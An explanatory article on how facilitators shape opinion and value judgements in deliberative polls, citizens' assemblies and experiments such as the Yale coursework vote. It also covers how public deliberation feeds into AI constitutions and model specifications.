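# How facilitators shape value judgements in public deliberation

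## Deliberation, facilitators and value judgements

Deliberative elicitation means collecting people's judgements after they have received information and exchanged or examined reasons. Participants get a briefing, some hours or days of discussion and a chance to reconsider before answering, whereas an ordinary opinion survey records whatever answer they already have. Public authorities use such exercises on questions from urban planning to health care, and since 2023 some AI companies have gathered public input in related ways to decide how their systems should behave.

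A group discussion of this kind usually has a facilitator, the person or software that guides it. Many sources call this role "moderator". The facilitator sets the rules, asks questions, decides who speaks next and often sums up at the end. A passive facilitator only keeps time and order, leaving the content to participants, while an active one also probes, reframes, raises missing views or summarises. There are many degrees in between. An active facilitator can still be impartial, favouring no answer to the question being discussed. But even an impartial facilitator can influence the discussion, since a neutral question can change what people go on to say.

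### From the first questionnaire to the second

The deliberative poll is the clearest example of the usual steps. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised it in 1988, and organisers have since run it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. Organisers first survey a random sample of the population, then invite members of the sample to a weekend meeting and send them briefing materials that set out competing arguments. At the meeting, they randomly assign participants to small groups with trained moderators, according to a Stanford University flyer on the method. Each group discusses the issue and works out questions, which its members put to rival experts and politicians. At the end, participants answer the original questionnaire again in private.

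A small group drawn purely by lot can easily end up with too many graduates or too few young people. Claudia Chwalisz, in work for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, explains that organisers usually address this by combining random selection with stratification, so that the group's make-up roughly matches census data. The resulting group of citizens, who deliberate on a public question, is called a mini-public.

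An opinion shift is the difference between a participant's answers before and after a stage of the exercise. Shifts are common. *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, a review by the British public participation charity Involve, reports that Fishkin found significant change on 72% of 58 indices in nine national deliberative polls. All 58 measured attitudes to policy, so they do not directly show how value judgements change. The studies in the review also differ on what causes the shifts. Some credit the information and the private thinking it prompts, while others credit the talk between citizens. Pressure to conform is another possible cause. A simple comparison of answers before and after cannot separate these causes. Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, describe the "treatment" as a package of briefing materials, moderated small groups and plenary sessions, so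 the comparison cannot isolate the moderators' contribution either.

Two questionnaires also don't show how often participants change their minds between them. In a Danish poll held in 2000 on joining the euro, again a policy question, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, so the share on neither side fell from 18% to 1%. Involve adds that at least a fifth of the participants changed their minds more than once. An unchanged answer can also be informative. Fishkin argues that a view which survives serious discussion deserves more weight than the same view given off the top of the head.

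### Polls, assemblies, focus groups and interviews

In a deliberative poll, each member fills in a questionnaire alone, and the result is a spread of individual answers, so the group doesn't have to agree. A citizens' assembly, however, has to produce a joint text. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines it as a group of people, chosen by lottery, who learn about a subject and use facilitated deliberation to find common ground and write collective recommendations. People may also call it a citizens' jury, panel or council, depending on its size and country.

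Assemblies take longer than deliberative polls. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a comparison of close to 300 deliberative processes, sets at least four full days in person as the standard for informed recommendations. In the OECD's recommended sequence, members first define the values that will guide them and hear from experts and stakeholders. They then weigh the evidence with the help of skilled facilitators and draft recommendations in their own words, and the public authority responds to each one with reasons. Members therefore make value judgements at the start, often as an agreed list, and a facilitator who helps to write that list influences everything that follows. The format also affects what counts as good facilitation. Facilitators in an assembly are expected to steer people toward common ground, but doing so in a deliberative poll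 could distort the results.

A focus group is smaller and looser. A researcher brings together perhaps six to ten people, often because they have something in common, to hear how they talk about a subject. They usually get little or no briefing, and the record is a transcript and the researcher's reading of it. A one-to-one interview has no other participants, so there is no majority to conform to and nobody to talk over a shy person, but the interviewer's questions have more influence because nobody else is contributing. An interview is deliberative only if the interviewer supplies information or asks the person to examine reasons.

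### Value judgements and the problem of checking them

A value judgement is about what matters or what ought to be done, while a factual belief is about how things are. Policy opinions also concern what ought to be done, but they depend heavily on beliefs about consequences. For example, someone may favour a tax because she expects it to cut pollution, and stop supporting it if she learns that it does not.

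Published results often mix factual beliefs, value judgements and policy opinions. Stanford University lists a 2007 poll in Sofia about Bulgaria's Roma minority, in which agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease" rose from 60% to 69%, while support for hiring more Roma police officers rose from 32% to 56%. The first statement is a factual belief, though its wording is loaded, and the second is a policy opinion. In a 2008 Hungarian poll on unemployment, agreement that "finding a job is one's own responsibility", which is closer to a pure value judgement, rose from 26% to 44%. Support for the stricter welfare policy of paying benefits only to those who work for them nevertheless fell from 27% to 15%, so inferring the group's values from its policy opinions would have given the wrong answer.

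Factual beliefs can be compared with the world. Crime and health statistics bear on the Sofia statement, and in principle they show whether nine more points of agreement brought the group nearer the truth. No statistic does this for the Hungarian one. A researcher can ask whether a person's value judgements contradict each other, whether they last, and whether she stands by them after hearing the case against, but each of these tests leads back to the person. (Whether she had a settled preference at all before someone asked is a further dispute.)

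Even a clear answer may not reveal the value behind it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset in which people choose the better of two AI replies. A user has typed a sentence of nonsense words, and both replies politely ask for clarification. The annotator prefers the longer one, explaining in writing that she found the shorter reply "a little snarky" and its request to rephrase in English dismissive. Without her explanation, an outsider would probably guess that she valued detail, because the recorded choice fits either value. A system trained on that guess would learn to be wordy instead of courteous. Asking for reasons helps here, but it also gives the asker another chance to influence the answer.

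### Eight people and a painful truth

In an invented example, eight people meet to discuss whether an AI assistant should tell a distressed user a painful truth. Before they talk, each gives a private rating from 0 (never) to 10 (always). The ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2.9. The discussion could go at least four ways.

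Suppose the facilitator stays silent. The two people who gave 8 and 9 are used to meetings and fill most of the hour, so the group hears mainly the case for honesty. Suppose instead that the facilitator calls on a quiet member who gave a 2. She describes hearing a diagnosis over the phone, alone, and taking in nothing else that day, and several people lower their ratings. In a third version, the facilitator asks everyone what can be said for the other side, and people at both ends find more merit in it than they expected. In a fourth, the facilitator closes with "so we agree that both honesty and kindness matter". Nobody wants to be the one to object, and people at both ends move toward the middle.

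| What the facilitator does | Second ratings | Average | Standard deviation | What the notes contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 6 | 2.9 | Mostly arguments for honesty |
| Calls on the quiet member | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 4 | 2.5 | Her story and the replies to it |
| Asks about the other side | 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5 | 1.7 | Reasons on both sides |
| Sums up with "so we agree" | 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5 | 1.7 | One sentence of agreement |

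The last two runs have identical ratings. Both show convergence, which means that the spread of answers within a group narrowed. The term applies whatever the cause, whether people weighed new reasons or merely avoided a quarrel. A study that published only the average would show no change in either run, although six of the eight people changed their ratings.

Researchers often use Cohen's d to compare results across different scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The silent run and the run with the quiet member end 2 points apart, with a pooled standard deviation of 2.7, so d is about 0.74. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

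A difference that size between two real groups would still prove little, because any two groups of eight people differ. A researcher needs many groups and random assignment, in which chance decides which group gets which kind of facilitation, so that talkative or stubborn people do not end up mostly on one side of the comparison. A control group answers the same questions at the same times without the element under study, which shows how far answers would have moved anyway. With random assignment and a control group, the researcher can estimate the facilitator effect, the part of the variation in outcomes that is due to who facilitated or how. The deliberative poll randomly assigns participants to small groups, which spreads people fairly among the moderators, but researchers cannot tell which of the moderators' actions mattered unless the organisers also vary what the moderators do.

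The facilitator's closing sentence sounds pluralist, but "pluralist" can mean two things: that several values carry weight and none always overrides the rest, or that a shared system should accommodate people who rank those values differently. A person may accept either view without the other. The participant who gave a 9 might think that honesty always outweighs kindness and still want the assistant to let users choose a gentler setting. Another might weigh the two case by case and want one firm rule for everybody. The group can agree that "both honesty and kindness matter" without accepting either view, because the sentence leaves open what the assistant should do when the two conflict. A rating of 5 is not evidence of pluralism either, because people who are unsure or bored also choose the middle of a scale.

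### How the answers reach an AI system

AI companies have already had to answer the eight people's question in writing. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its AI model Claude to have, rules out even white lies. In one example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not necessarily reply that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner did not have at the time. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a similar document for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2025) asks for empathy toward users in distress and tells the model to avoid "unrealistic reassurances".

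Developers can use such texts directly in training a model. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in Constitutional AI, developers first train the model on answers revised to fit written principles, then use those principles instead of human ratings as the source of feedback. If a facilitator's summary becomes one of the principles, it affects conversations with people who never took part in the deliberation and cannot object to the wording.

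Developers have tried putting public input into this process. Anthropic (2023) invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own using Polis, an online platform for voting on short statements. The company distilled 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes into 75 principles, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the resulting constitution was used to fine-tune a language model. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample replies to sensitive prompts, and the company changed its Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements. Both exercises collected value judgements about AI behaviour, but Anthropic's was closer to a running vote than to a discussion, and OpenAI's was a survey. OpenAI concedes that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, that it never checked the final proposals with participants,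 and that people need more time to deliberate.

Software now does some of the summarising too. An AI facilitator is a language model that questions participants, guides their discussion or writes up their views. Bell and colleagues use language models to write up views. One model rewrites people's statements as general principles. The statements are then clustered, and a model summarises those nearest the centre of each cluster. In one of their examples, a person's four sentences become three principles, none of which corresponds to the person's "Always be respectful". The omission is minor, and the printed list may be abridged, but a participant would notice it only if someone showed her the result.

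Public deliberation has had limited influence on AI companies so far. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds that efforts to democratise alignment do not seem to have caught on in practice, and Anthropic's own staff wrote the current constitution for Claude. The legal critique *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that such a thorough company document appears to settle questions the public should still be debating.

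A summary written after a real deliberation can do the same on a smaller scale. Beltoft and colleagues propose that an AI constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would include minority wordings with the same standing as the main one. A disagreement would qualify as contested only if it persists after informed deliberation, concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle, and belongs to a constituency rather than a few individuals. "So we agree that both honesty and kindness matter" would enter such a document as settled. Whether the underlying disagreement should be marked as contested would depend on whether those who put kindness first share a social position or just happened to sit at the same table, which a group of eight people cannot show.

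## Facilitation styles from passive to active

A facilitator does dozens of things in an afternoon, and her facilitation style is the pattern of how often, in what way and at what moments she intervenes. Researchers have usually placed styles on a single scale from doing little to doing a lot.

### Dillard's continuum

In 2006 Ryfe developed an early version of the scale from passive to active, grading facilitators from weak to strong at National Issues Forums, meetings where Americans discuss a public problem. Xue (2024), in *Exploring Planners’ Facilitation Styles in Public Participation*, reports Ryfe's finding that people made longer statements and told more stories under weak facilitation, though Ryfe had too few cases for firm conclusions. Dillard, who also studied these forums, extended the scale in 2013 into a continuum of passive, moderate and involved facilitators.

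Dillard compared the three types by their conversational moves, discursive strategies and kinds of talk. The kinds of talk come from a scheme by Stromer-Galley, which separates talk about the problem, talk about the process, social talk and "metatalk", or talk about the talk. For example, "Let's go to the next question" is talk about the process, and "What would that mean for someone who can't drive?" is talk about the problem.

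Researchers later applied the continuum to three meetings in Magdeburg, Germany. In the meeting they classed as passive, participants had a briefing and materials but no facilitator. The moderate facilitator planned activities, set small tasks and prompted people along the way. The involved facilitator talked with one participant at a time while the rest listened, so nearly every exchange went through her.

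Passive and active facilitation both carry risks. *The Magic Sauce* (Epstein and Leshed, 2016) cites Dillard's concern that vocal interest groups may take over from a passive facilitator, and other researchers' concern that an involved facilitator may introduce bias or limit participants' autonomy.

Xue objects to the way Dillard and others coded what facilitators do. Stromer-Galley designed her coding scheme for people debating an issue, but facilitators' remarks have a different purpose. The scheme also leaves out anything non-verbal. Xue studied six online public consultations on a US county's ten-year plan, in which facilitators typed comments into a document on a shared screen and so could affect the record without speaking. All six meetings followed the same format, but one facilitator mostly read aloud and typed, another recorded comments without discussing them, and a third kept asking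 for more detail. Xue sorted the facilitators into two main types with variants instead of placing them on a single scale. The thesis describes the facilitators' conduct and did not measure anyone's opinions or values.

### Landwehr's five tasks

In 2014 Landwehr listed five tasks that a facilitator may take on. Constituting the deliberation means setting it up with a question and ground rules. Enforcing rules includes tasks such as managing turns and time. Rationalising communication means holding people to reasons and keeping emotions out of the discussion. Securing inclusion and a plurality of arguments is two jobs, since all eight people in the invented meeting could speak without anyone arguing for the other side. The last task is summarising or aggregating what people have said, sometimes into a decision.

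Rationalising communication is awkward when the subject is values. The quiet member's emotional account of her diagnosis was also an argument for kindness, but a facilitator who insisted on reasoned argument might have cut it short.

Landwehr also suggests a continuum, from merely organising a deliberation to interpreting and aggregating its results. But a facilitator need not take on the tasks in that order. *Online Deliberation Design* (2013) points out that a facilitator can adopt any subset of the possible roles. Five tasks allow 32 combinations (2⁵), ignoring differences in how much of each task the facilitator does. A count of tasks would give the same score to a facilitator who only enforces rules and one who only summarises.

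### Amount, kind and partiality

Facilitators can intervene a great deal without contributing to the content of the discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language model repeatedly messaged groups during a ten-minute discussion, and its messages were much longer than those of human facilitators. The researchers allowed it to organise information but not to make recommendations. Participants appreciated the organising but found the model more distracting than a human facilitator. The experiment concerned group decisions, so it does not show how such messages affect value judgements.

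The kind of intervention also matters. Epstein and Leshed distinguish administrative moderation, such as removing duplicate posts and policing the rules, from interactive moderation, such as encouraging replies and drawing out relevant information. In the studies they review, purely administrative moderation sometimes made participants suspicious or shut out already underrepresented groups, while interactive moderation brought more engagement and wider inclusion. In their own case, an online policy consultation on US debt-collection rules, moderators posted 250 responses to 956 comments. These counts do not distinguish requests for evidence from explanations of how the site worked.

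Riskin's scheme, which *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites, classifies mediators by whether their stance is evaluative or facilitative and whether they frame the dispute narrowly or broadly. The two axes are separate, so a mediator can frame a dispute broadly without judging who is right.

A facilitator can be active and still be impartial. The National Issues Forums Institute's training slides, *Introduction to Moderating for Deliberation* (NIFI, 2025), ask moderators to stay neutral by neither agreeing nor disagreeing with participants, but also to ask probing questions and invite views held by people outside the group. In *Effective Facilitation for Deliberation*, Carcasson (2014) warns facilitators to be careful even with "good point!", since praise evaluates what someone has said. He still wants facilitators to be engaged, and thinks they should be passionate about democracy.

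Conversely, some facilitators intervene little but have a stake in the answer. The planners in Xue's study had generally helped to draft the goals that their meetings discussed, and someone in that position could say almost nothing and still want the draft kept. Facilitators can also take sides openly, and *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) tests what happens when they do. Such partiality can accompany any amount of intervention.

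An impartial facilitator still has influence. *Are They Doing What They Are Supposed to Do?* (Li, Ziwoya and colleagues, 2013) assesses the Australian Citizens' Parliament and notes that facilitators can shape which topics a group discusses and who speaks.

### Stanford's passive style, in person and in software

Deliberative polling has some of the clearest written rules for passive facilitation. Stanford's one-page guidelines tell moderators not to express opinions, take polls by show of hands, add outside information or correct false statements. The guidelines also say that moderators need not seek consensus and that less intervention is better. These rules suit deliberative polling because participants give their final answers privately. A show of hands would reveal the majority view, and a moderator who supplied facts would give one group information that other groups lacked. The *Online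 Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide* also reminds moderators that participants are not there to convince one another.

The rule against correcting false statements is the hardest to defend. If someone in the invented meeting falsely claims that nearly all patients want to hear bad news at once, others may raise their ratings as a result, and the moderator is not allowed to correct the claim. The method relies on the briefing materials, the experts and the other participants to correct it.

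*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how Stanford turned the guidelines into an online platform with no human moderator. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

| Guideline for a human moderator | What the platform does instead |
|---|---|
| Express no opinions | Avoids normative language, summaries and positions |
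| Take no hand polls | Holds anonymous polls, on process only |
| Add no outside information | Displays only arguments vetted in advance |
| Do not correct false statements | Does no fact-checking, but shows vetted information at the relevant time |
| Do not seek consensus | Encourages open-ended exploration |
| Encourage everyone to talk | Runs a speaking queue, caps turns and prompts quiet people |
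| Get participants talking to each other | Has no moderator persona to talk to |
| Ensure balanced opinions | Presents a balanced agenda and suggests neglected arguments |

A participant clicks a button to speak and has 45 seconds by default, while others wait in a queue that everyone can see. Anyone can call a vote on moving to the next item, which passes if more than half of those answering agree and at least two people vote in favour. If the group is still on the same item at 120% of the allotted time, the software moves it on. Human supervisors can watch a room unseen, message a participant or block someone, and they decide what to do when the software or a participant reports abuse. In trials comparing the software with human moderators, participants' opinions shifted similarly.

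The last row of the table contains an active element. When nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, the software sends everyone in the room a "speaking nudge", a short on-screen prompt. It also sends one to anyone who has been silent for a set time, typically three minutes. Some nudges are only invitations to speak. Others contain a question about the person's view of the argument that the group has discussed least. Raising a missing view is active facilitation, even if the argument comes from a list that the organisers approved beforehand.

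Human moderators of deliberative polls have done something similar. In Europolis, a 2009 poll on migration policy, they had to keep small groups on topic and focused on all the arguments, according to *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*. But a group can hear a human moderator ask about a neglected argument, whereas an individual nudge on the platform is private. If the recipient raises the argument, the others may assume she thought of it herself, and a researcher reading only the transcript could make the same mistake.

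The organisers' list also determines which arguments count as neglected. If they prepared six arguments for honesty and two for kindness, nudges could ensure that the group discussed all eight, but honesty would still have three times as many. Nudges would also never suggest an argument missing from the list. Gelauff and colleagues mention that the software skips some nudges at random so that its designers can estimate how well they work. Researchers could use the same skips to test whether suggesting an argument changes what a group goes on to discuss.

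### Three meetings in Magdeburg

The Magdeburg researchers compared three styles. In June 2019 they gave 17 residents the same briefing and materials, and up to three hours to recommend ways of making the city centre more pedestrian-friendly. Five people worked without a facilitator. Seven took part in a "multi-method" meeting, where a professional facilitator led them through individual, small-group and plenary work. The other five had "dynamic facilitation", in which they sat in a row facing the facilitator and four flip charts. She drew out each person's ideas in turn, protected the speaker from interruptions and wrote down what she heard.

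The researchers coded video recordings for speaking time and interruptions, and surveyed participants afterwards. The last three rows of the table show average survey answers, where higher numbers mean more satisfaction, greater difference or greater ease.

| | Self-organised | Multi-method | Dynamic facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Type on Dillard's continuum | Passive | Moderate | Involved |
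| Landwehr's tasks covered | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Length of meeting | 1 h 45 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 45 min |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Perceived difference between perspectives | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Ease of contributing ideas | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Of the two facilitated meetings, the one that used dynamic facilitation ranks as more involved on Dillard's continuum, but the multi-method meeting covered more of the tasks on Landwehr's list, because only its facilitator summarised and aggregated. She also did more to bring in missing views, by having participants telephone acquaintances who might disagree with them and study profiles of people the group did not represent, such as a delivery driver and a young woman who uses a wheelchair. The dynamic facilitator controlled the conversation more tightly but supplied less of its content.

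In the self-organised group, the participants divided parts of the facilitator's role among themselves. A man proposed a way of working, and nobody objected aloud, although the researchers noticed a frown and raised eyebrows. He took up 31.4% of the speaking time, when an equal share would have been 20%. Others made a woman the scribe, remarking that women mostly have better handwriting, and she then used the printed template to hold the group to each topic. A contributor to *Opening the black box* says that groups without a facilitator still have power dynamics.

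Facilitation did not even out speaking time. The distribution looked similar in all three meetings, which surprised the researchers. In each meeting, the two people who spoke least were women. Dynamic facilitation brought the longest contributions and the fewest interruptions. *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* (von Schneidemesser, Stasiak and Oppold, 2023), the researchers' own summary, adds that the self-organised group was the least satisfied with its outcome but produced the most output.

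The dynamic group also perceived by far the widest differences between perspectives. Von Schneidemesser and colleagues suggest that its members may have noticed disagreements that the other groups missed, but the group may also have disagreed more to begin with. Nobody recorded participants' views before the meetings, so the study cannot show which explanation is right or whether opinions on policy or values changed.

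A questionnaire beforehand would have helped, but groups of five to seven would still be too small. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.9, as in the honesty example, and a researcher randomly forms one group of five and one of seven. Before anyone speaks, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2.9²/5 + 2.9²/7), about 1.7 points. If the researcher compared only final ratings, a facilitator effect would need a Cohen's d of at least 1.6, twice the usual threshold for a large effect, to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance.

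Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that participants are independent, even after three hours of talking with each other. With one group per style, a researcher also cannot separate the effect of the style from that of the facilitator or a single persuasive participant. The Magdeburg researchers call their study exploratory. It usefully shows what each style looks like in practice.

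### A coding sheet

An observer could record the amount, kind and partiality of facilitation separately on one sheet. To measure the amount, she would count the facilitator's interventions after the opening instructions and, if there is a transcript, calculate the facilitator's share of the words. To record the kind, she would label each intervention as procedure, inclusion, probing, new content or summary. An intervention may have two labels.

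To measure partiality, she marks whether each intervention favours one answer. If *h* of the *n* interventions favour honesty and *k* favour kindness, the net lean is (*h* − *k*)/*n*. She should also record the total lean, (*h* + *k*)/*n*, which is the share of interventions that favour either answer. A facilitator who makes ten interventions and says "good point!" to three speakers on each side has a net lean of 0, because she treated the sides equally, but a total lean of 0.6, because she judged an argument in six of the ten.

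An observer can test whether an intervention favours an answer by asking whether the facilitator would have done the same if the opinions were reversed. Calling on the quiet member passes this test if the facilitator chose her because she was quiet and would also have called on a quiet member who gave a 9. The intervention is then impartial, even though the average fell afterwards.

| | Stays silent | Calls on the quiet member | Asks about the other side | Sums up with "so we agree" |
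|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount: interventions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kind | None | Inclusion | Probing | Summary |
| Partiality: favours honesty or kindness | No | No | No | No |
| Average rating afterwards | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The three runs with an intervention differ only in the kind of intervention. Its amount and partiality are the same in all three, so a scale based on amount alone would put them at the same point.

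The last "No" in the partiality row depends on the question being discussed. The sentence "So we agree that both honesty and kindness matter" favours neither side on whether the assistant should tell a painful truth. If the question were whether honesty always comes first, the same sentence would favour a pluralist answer, and the observer should mark it as partial. She therefore has to write the question at the top of the sheet before she starts coding.

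At least two observers should code each session independently. They can check their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If they agree on 80% of interventions and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

Silence is harder to code because observers would first have to agree on when the facilitator should have stepped in. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), a study of online discussions, most people chose not to intervene in most cases. Participants also judged the same discussion differently from one another, depending on which part they thought mattered most. Language models were much more confident than the humans, and in some cases most of the models disagreed with every human. An observer of the silent run can record that the facilitator did nothing while two people spoke for most of the hour, but would have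 to judge separately whether she should have intervened.

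## Facilitators who express a view

Moderators of deliberative polls must keep their opinions to themselves. In many meetings on city budgets and local development projects, however, facilitators are free to argue for one side, according to *Who Moderates the Moderators?*. Two studies that used random assignment provide evidence on how much such facilitators change the result. One, in a university course, measured students' preferences about their own coursework. The other, in a national consultation, measured opinions on economic policy. Neither study asked people directly for value judgements.

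### A binding vote on coursework

In the autumn of 2007, the 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale University chose some of their course requirements. They could write either three short papers or one short paper and one long one. They could take either a single final exam on the whole course or a midterm and a final that each covered part of it. The majority's choice applied to the whole class. A university ethics committee had approved the exercise as an experiment, but the students did not know they were in one.

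Within each class section, the researchers randomly divided students into groups of four to six, 24 groups in all, and gave each group a graduate student as moderator. The students first recorded their preferences in a confidential survey. They then discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, and afterwards did the same for the exam. For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned the moderator to stay neutral, argue for the first option or argue for the second, so the same moderator could be neutral on the writing requirement and then take a side on the exam.

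Advocates could only read out three short statements and nod or shake their heads while students spoke. The statements for the writing discussion are in the appendix. An advocate of three short papers began with "one little tip from my experience", saying that two good short papers might take less time than one long one. Halfway through, the advocate turned to exam preparation and said that three papers would cover three major exam topics. Just before the vote, the advocate argued that writing briefly is a useful skill for grant applications. Advocates of the long paper called the three short papers "superficial", and said that finding ideas is the hardest part and that the professor would let students use the short paper as a draft of the long one.

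Neutral moderators opened by stating the two options and closed by telling students that they had raised excellent points for both. The article says that these moderators also read three statements, but its script for the halfway point reads "Nothing". The advocates therefore spoke more often and for longer, as well as taking a side. This extra activity may not explain much of the result, though. In an experiment cited in the article, Farrar and colleagues (2009) found no robust difference in policy opinions between groups with active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed a view.

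### How far the votes moved

One option in each discussion turned out to be far more popular than the other, which the researchers had not expected.

| | Neutral moderator | Argued for the popular option | Argued for the unpopular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: number of students | 41 | 34 | 32 |
| Three short papers (popular) | 83% | 97% | 62.5% |
| One short and one long paper | 17% | 3% | 37.5% |
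| Exam: number of students | 49 | 31 | 27 |
| Midterm and final (popular) | 93.9% | 97% | 74.1% |
| Single final on the whole course | 6.1% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Indifferent about the exam | 0% | 3% | 7.4% |

On writing, advocacy raised support for the popular option by 14 percentage points and support for the unpopular one by 20.5. On exams, advocacy of the unpopular option cut support for the popular one by 19.8 points, as some students switched sides and others became indifferent. Advocacy of the popular exam option raised its support by only 3 points, which could easily be chance.

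Because support cannot rise above 100% (a ceiling effect), these figures do not show that it is harder to win votes for a popular option. In the neutral groups, 83% already chose short papers, so advocates of short papers could add at most 17 points, and they gained 14. Advocates of the long paper could add up to 83 points and gained about a quarter of that. On exams, the popular option had only 6 points left to gain.

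The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from almost zero to 28 points for advocacy of short papers, from almost zero to 41 points for advocacy of the long one, and from 4 to 36 points for advocacy of the unpopular exam option. When the researchers adjusted for students' initial preferences, advocacy of the long paper still had a significant effect of 23 points, but the effect of advocating short papers shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant. They put more weight on the writing discussion because some students had already heard a moderator take sides before they discussed exams.

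The experiment was small, so the differences amount to only a few votes each. Advocates of short papers gained about five more votes than the neutral groups' percentages would predict, and advocates of the long paper gained six or seven more. Advocates of the single final exam took about five votes from the other option.

### Persuasion and reinforcement

In *Participatory Decision Making*, an earlier paper on the experiment, Spada and Vreeland (2010) compared each student's ballot with that student's survey answer. Across both discussions, 17% changed their answer under a neutral moderator, and 38% did so when the moderator argued for an option they had not chosen. When the moderator argued for the option they already preferred, none of 58 changed. Spada and Vreeland call this their most striking result and conclude that moderators reinforce opinions more strongly than they change them.

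Sorting the same counts by students' initial preference gives a different picture. Each student appears twice in this table, once for each discussion.

| Initial preference | Changed under a neutral moderator | Changed when the moderator agreed | Changed when the moderator argued for another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular option | 1 of 69 | 0 of 53 | 10 of 49 |
| Unpopular option | 6 of 13 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 8 |
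| Undecided | 8 of 8 | (none possible) | 8 of 9 |

More than half of the changes under neutral moderators came from undecided students picking a side. The 58 students whose moderator agreed with them included no undecided students, since they had no preference to agree with. Of the 58, 53 already favoured the popular option, which almost nobody abandoned under a neutral moderator either. The evidence for reinforcement therefore depends on the other five, who held the unpopular view. All five kept it, but they are too few to support the paper's conclusion.

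The evidence for persuasion is stronger. Among students who started with the popular view, 10 of 49 gave it up when the moderator argued against it, compared with 1 of 69 under a neutral moderator. Because the ballot was secret, they had little reason to vote against their real preference to please the moderator. However, the moderator spoke last before the vote, and neither paper reports whether the new preferences lasted.

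### Twelve moderators

Only 12 moderators took part, each running between two and five groups. The main tests in the 2013 article treat students in the same group as independent because the groups were formed at random, but random grouping does not stop members from influencing one another afterwards.

Suppose votes within a group had a correlation of 0.2. With an average of about 4.5 students per group, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 3.5 × 0.2), or about 1.3, and the interval around the 20.5-point effect would include zero. In their earlier paper, Spada and Vreeland did allow for correlation within groups when they estimated how likely students were to switch. Advocacy of either unpopular option still had a significant effect, but advocacy of short papers did not.

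The fixed scripts were meant to limit differences between moderators, and some moderators said they felt "paralyzed" by the scripts. Even so, students who heard an argument for another option changed their answer in 49% of cases when the moderator claimed high ability and in 24% when the moderator claimed moderate ability. This might mean delivery matters even when the words are the same. But the moderators rated their own ability and the researchers did not randomise on it, so the difference may have another cause.

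### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

The UN Development Programme organised a national deliberation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off Central Africa. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2011, first printed in 2006), Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu used this deliberation to examine the influence of discussion leaders. They wrote that participatory decision-making was spreading in developing countries with little or no evidence of its claimed benefits.

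Spada and Vreeland report that the leaders were randomly selected from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and that some were randomly assigned to more than one group. Leaders therefore could not choose groups that already agreed with them. The researchers could also check whether groups that shared a leader gave more similar answers than groups with different leaders.

They did, and differences between leaders accounted for over one third of the variation in outcomes between groups. This does not mean that leaders changed a third of participants' minds or decided a third of the priorities. If every leader had pushed every group toward the same priority with equal success, differences between leaders would have accounted for none of the variation, even though the leaders had a large influence.

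The figure can also be too high, because groups with the same leader may resemble each other by chance. In a hypothetical study where 12 leaders each ran three groups and had no influence, differences between leaders would still account for about 31% of the variation on average (11/35). "One third" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many groups each leader ran. Humphreys and colleagues published a note on interpreting the figure and a confidence interval for it alongside their data.

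Groups' answers also correlated with their leaders' own preferences, and there was evidence that opinions had moved in the leaders' direction. But Humphreys and colleagues recorded those preferences a week after the deliberation, when a leader might already have adopted the group's view. They thought this unlikely because it would require leaders who were both highly influential and highly malleable. Still, a leader with no firm priorities beforehand might have adopted the group's during a lively meeting. Imai and Yamamoto later examined this kind of measurement error in a critical discussion of the study.

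Asking leaders for their preferences before the meeting, as *Who Moderates the Moderators?* recommends, would have removed that doubt, but groups might still have followed their leaders for reasons other than their opinions. Although leaders were randomly assigned to groups, they held their own opinions, so those who favoured one priority might also have been more experienced or better known. The Yale researchers avoided this problem by assigning the opinions.

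### Authority, arguments, approval and agenda

A facilitator who takes a side can influence participants in several ways. They may defer to her as an authority, or she may raise an argument that nobody else would have thought of. She may show people what she wants to hear by approving of some comments and not others. She may also use her control of the agenda to give more time to the topics where her side is strongest.

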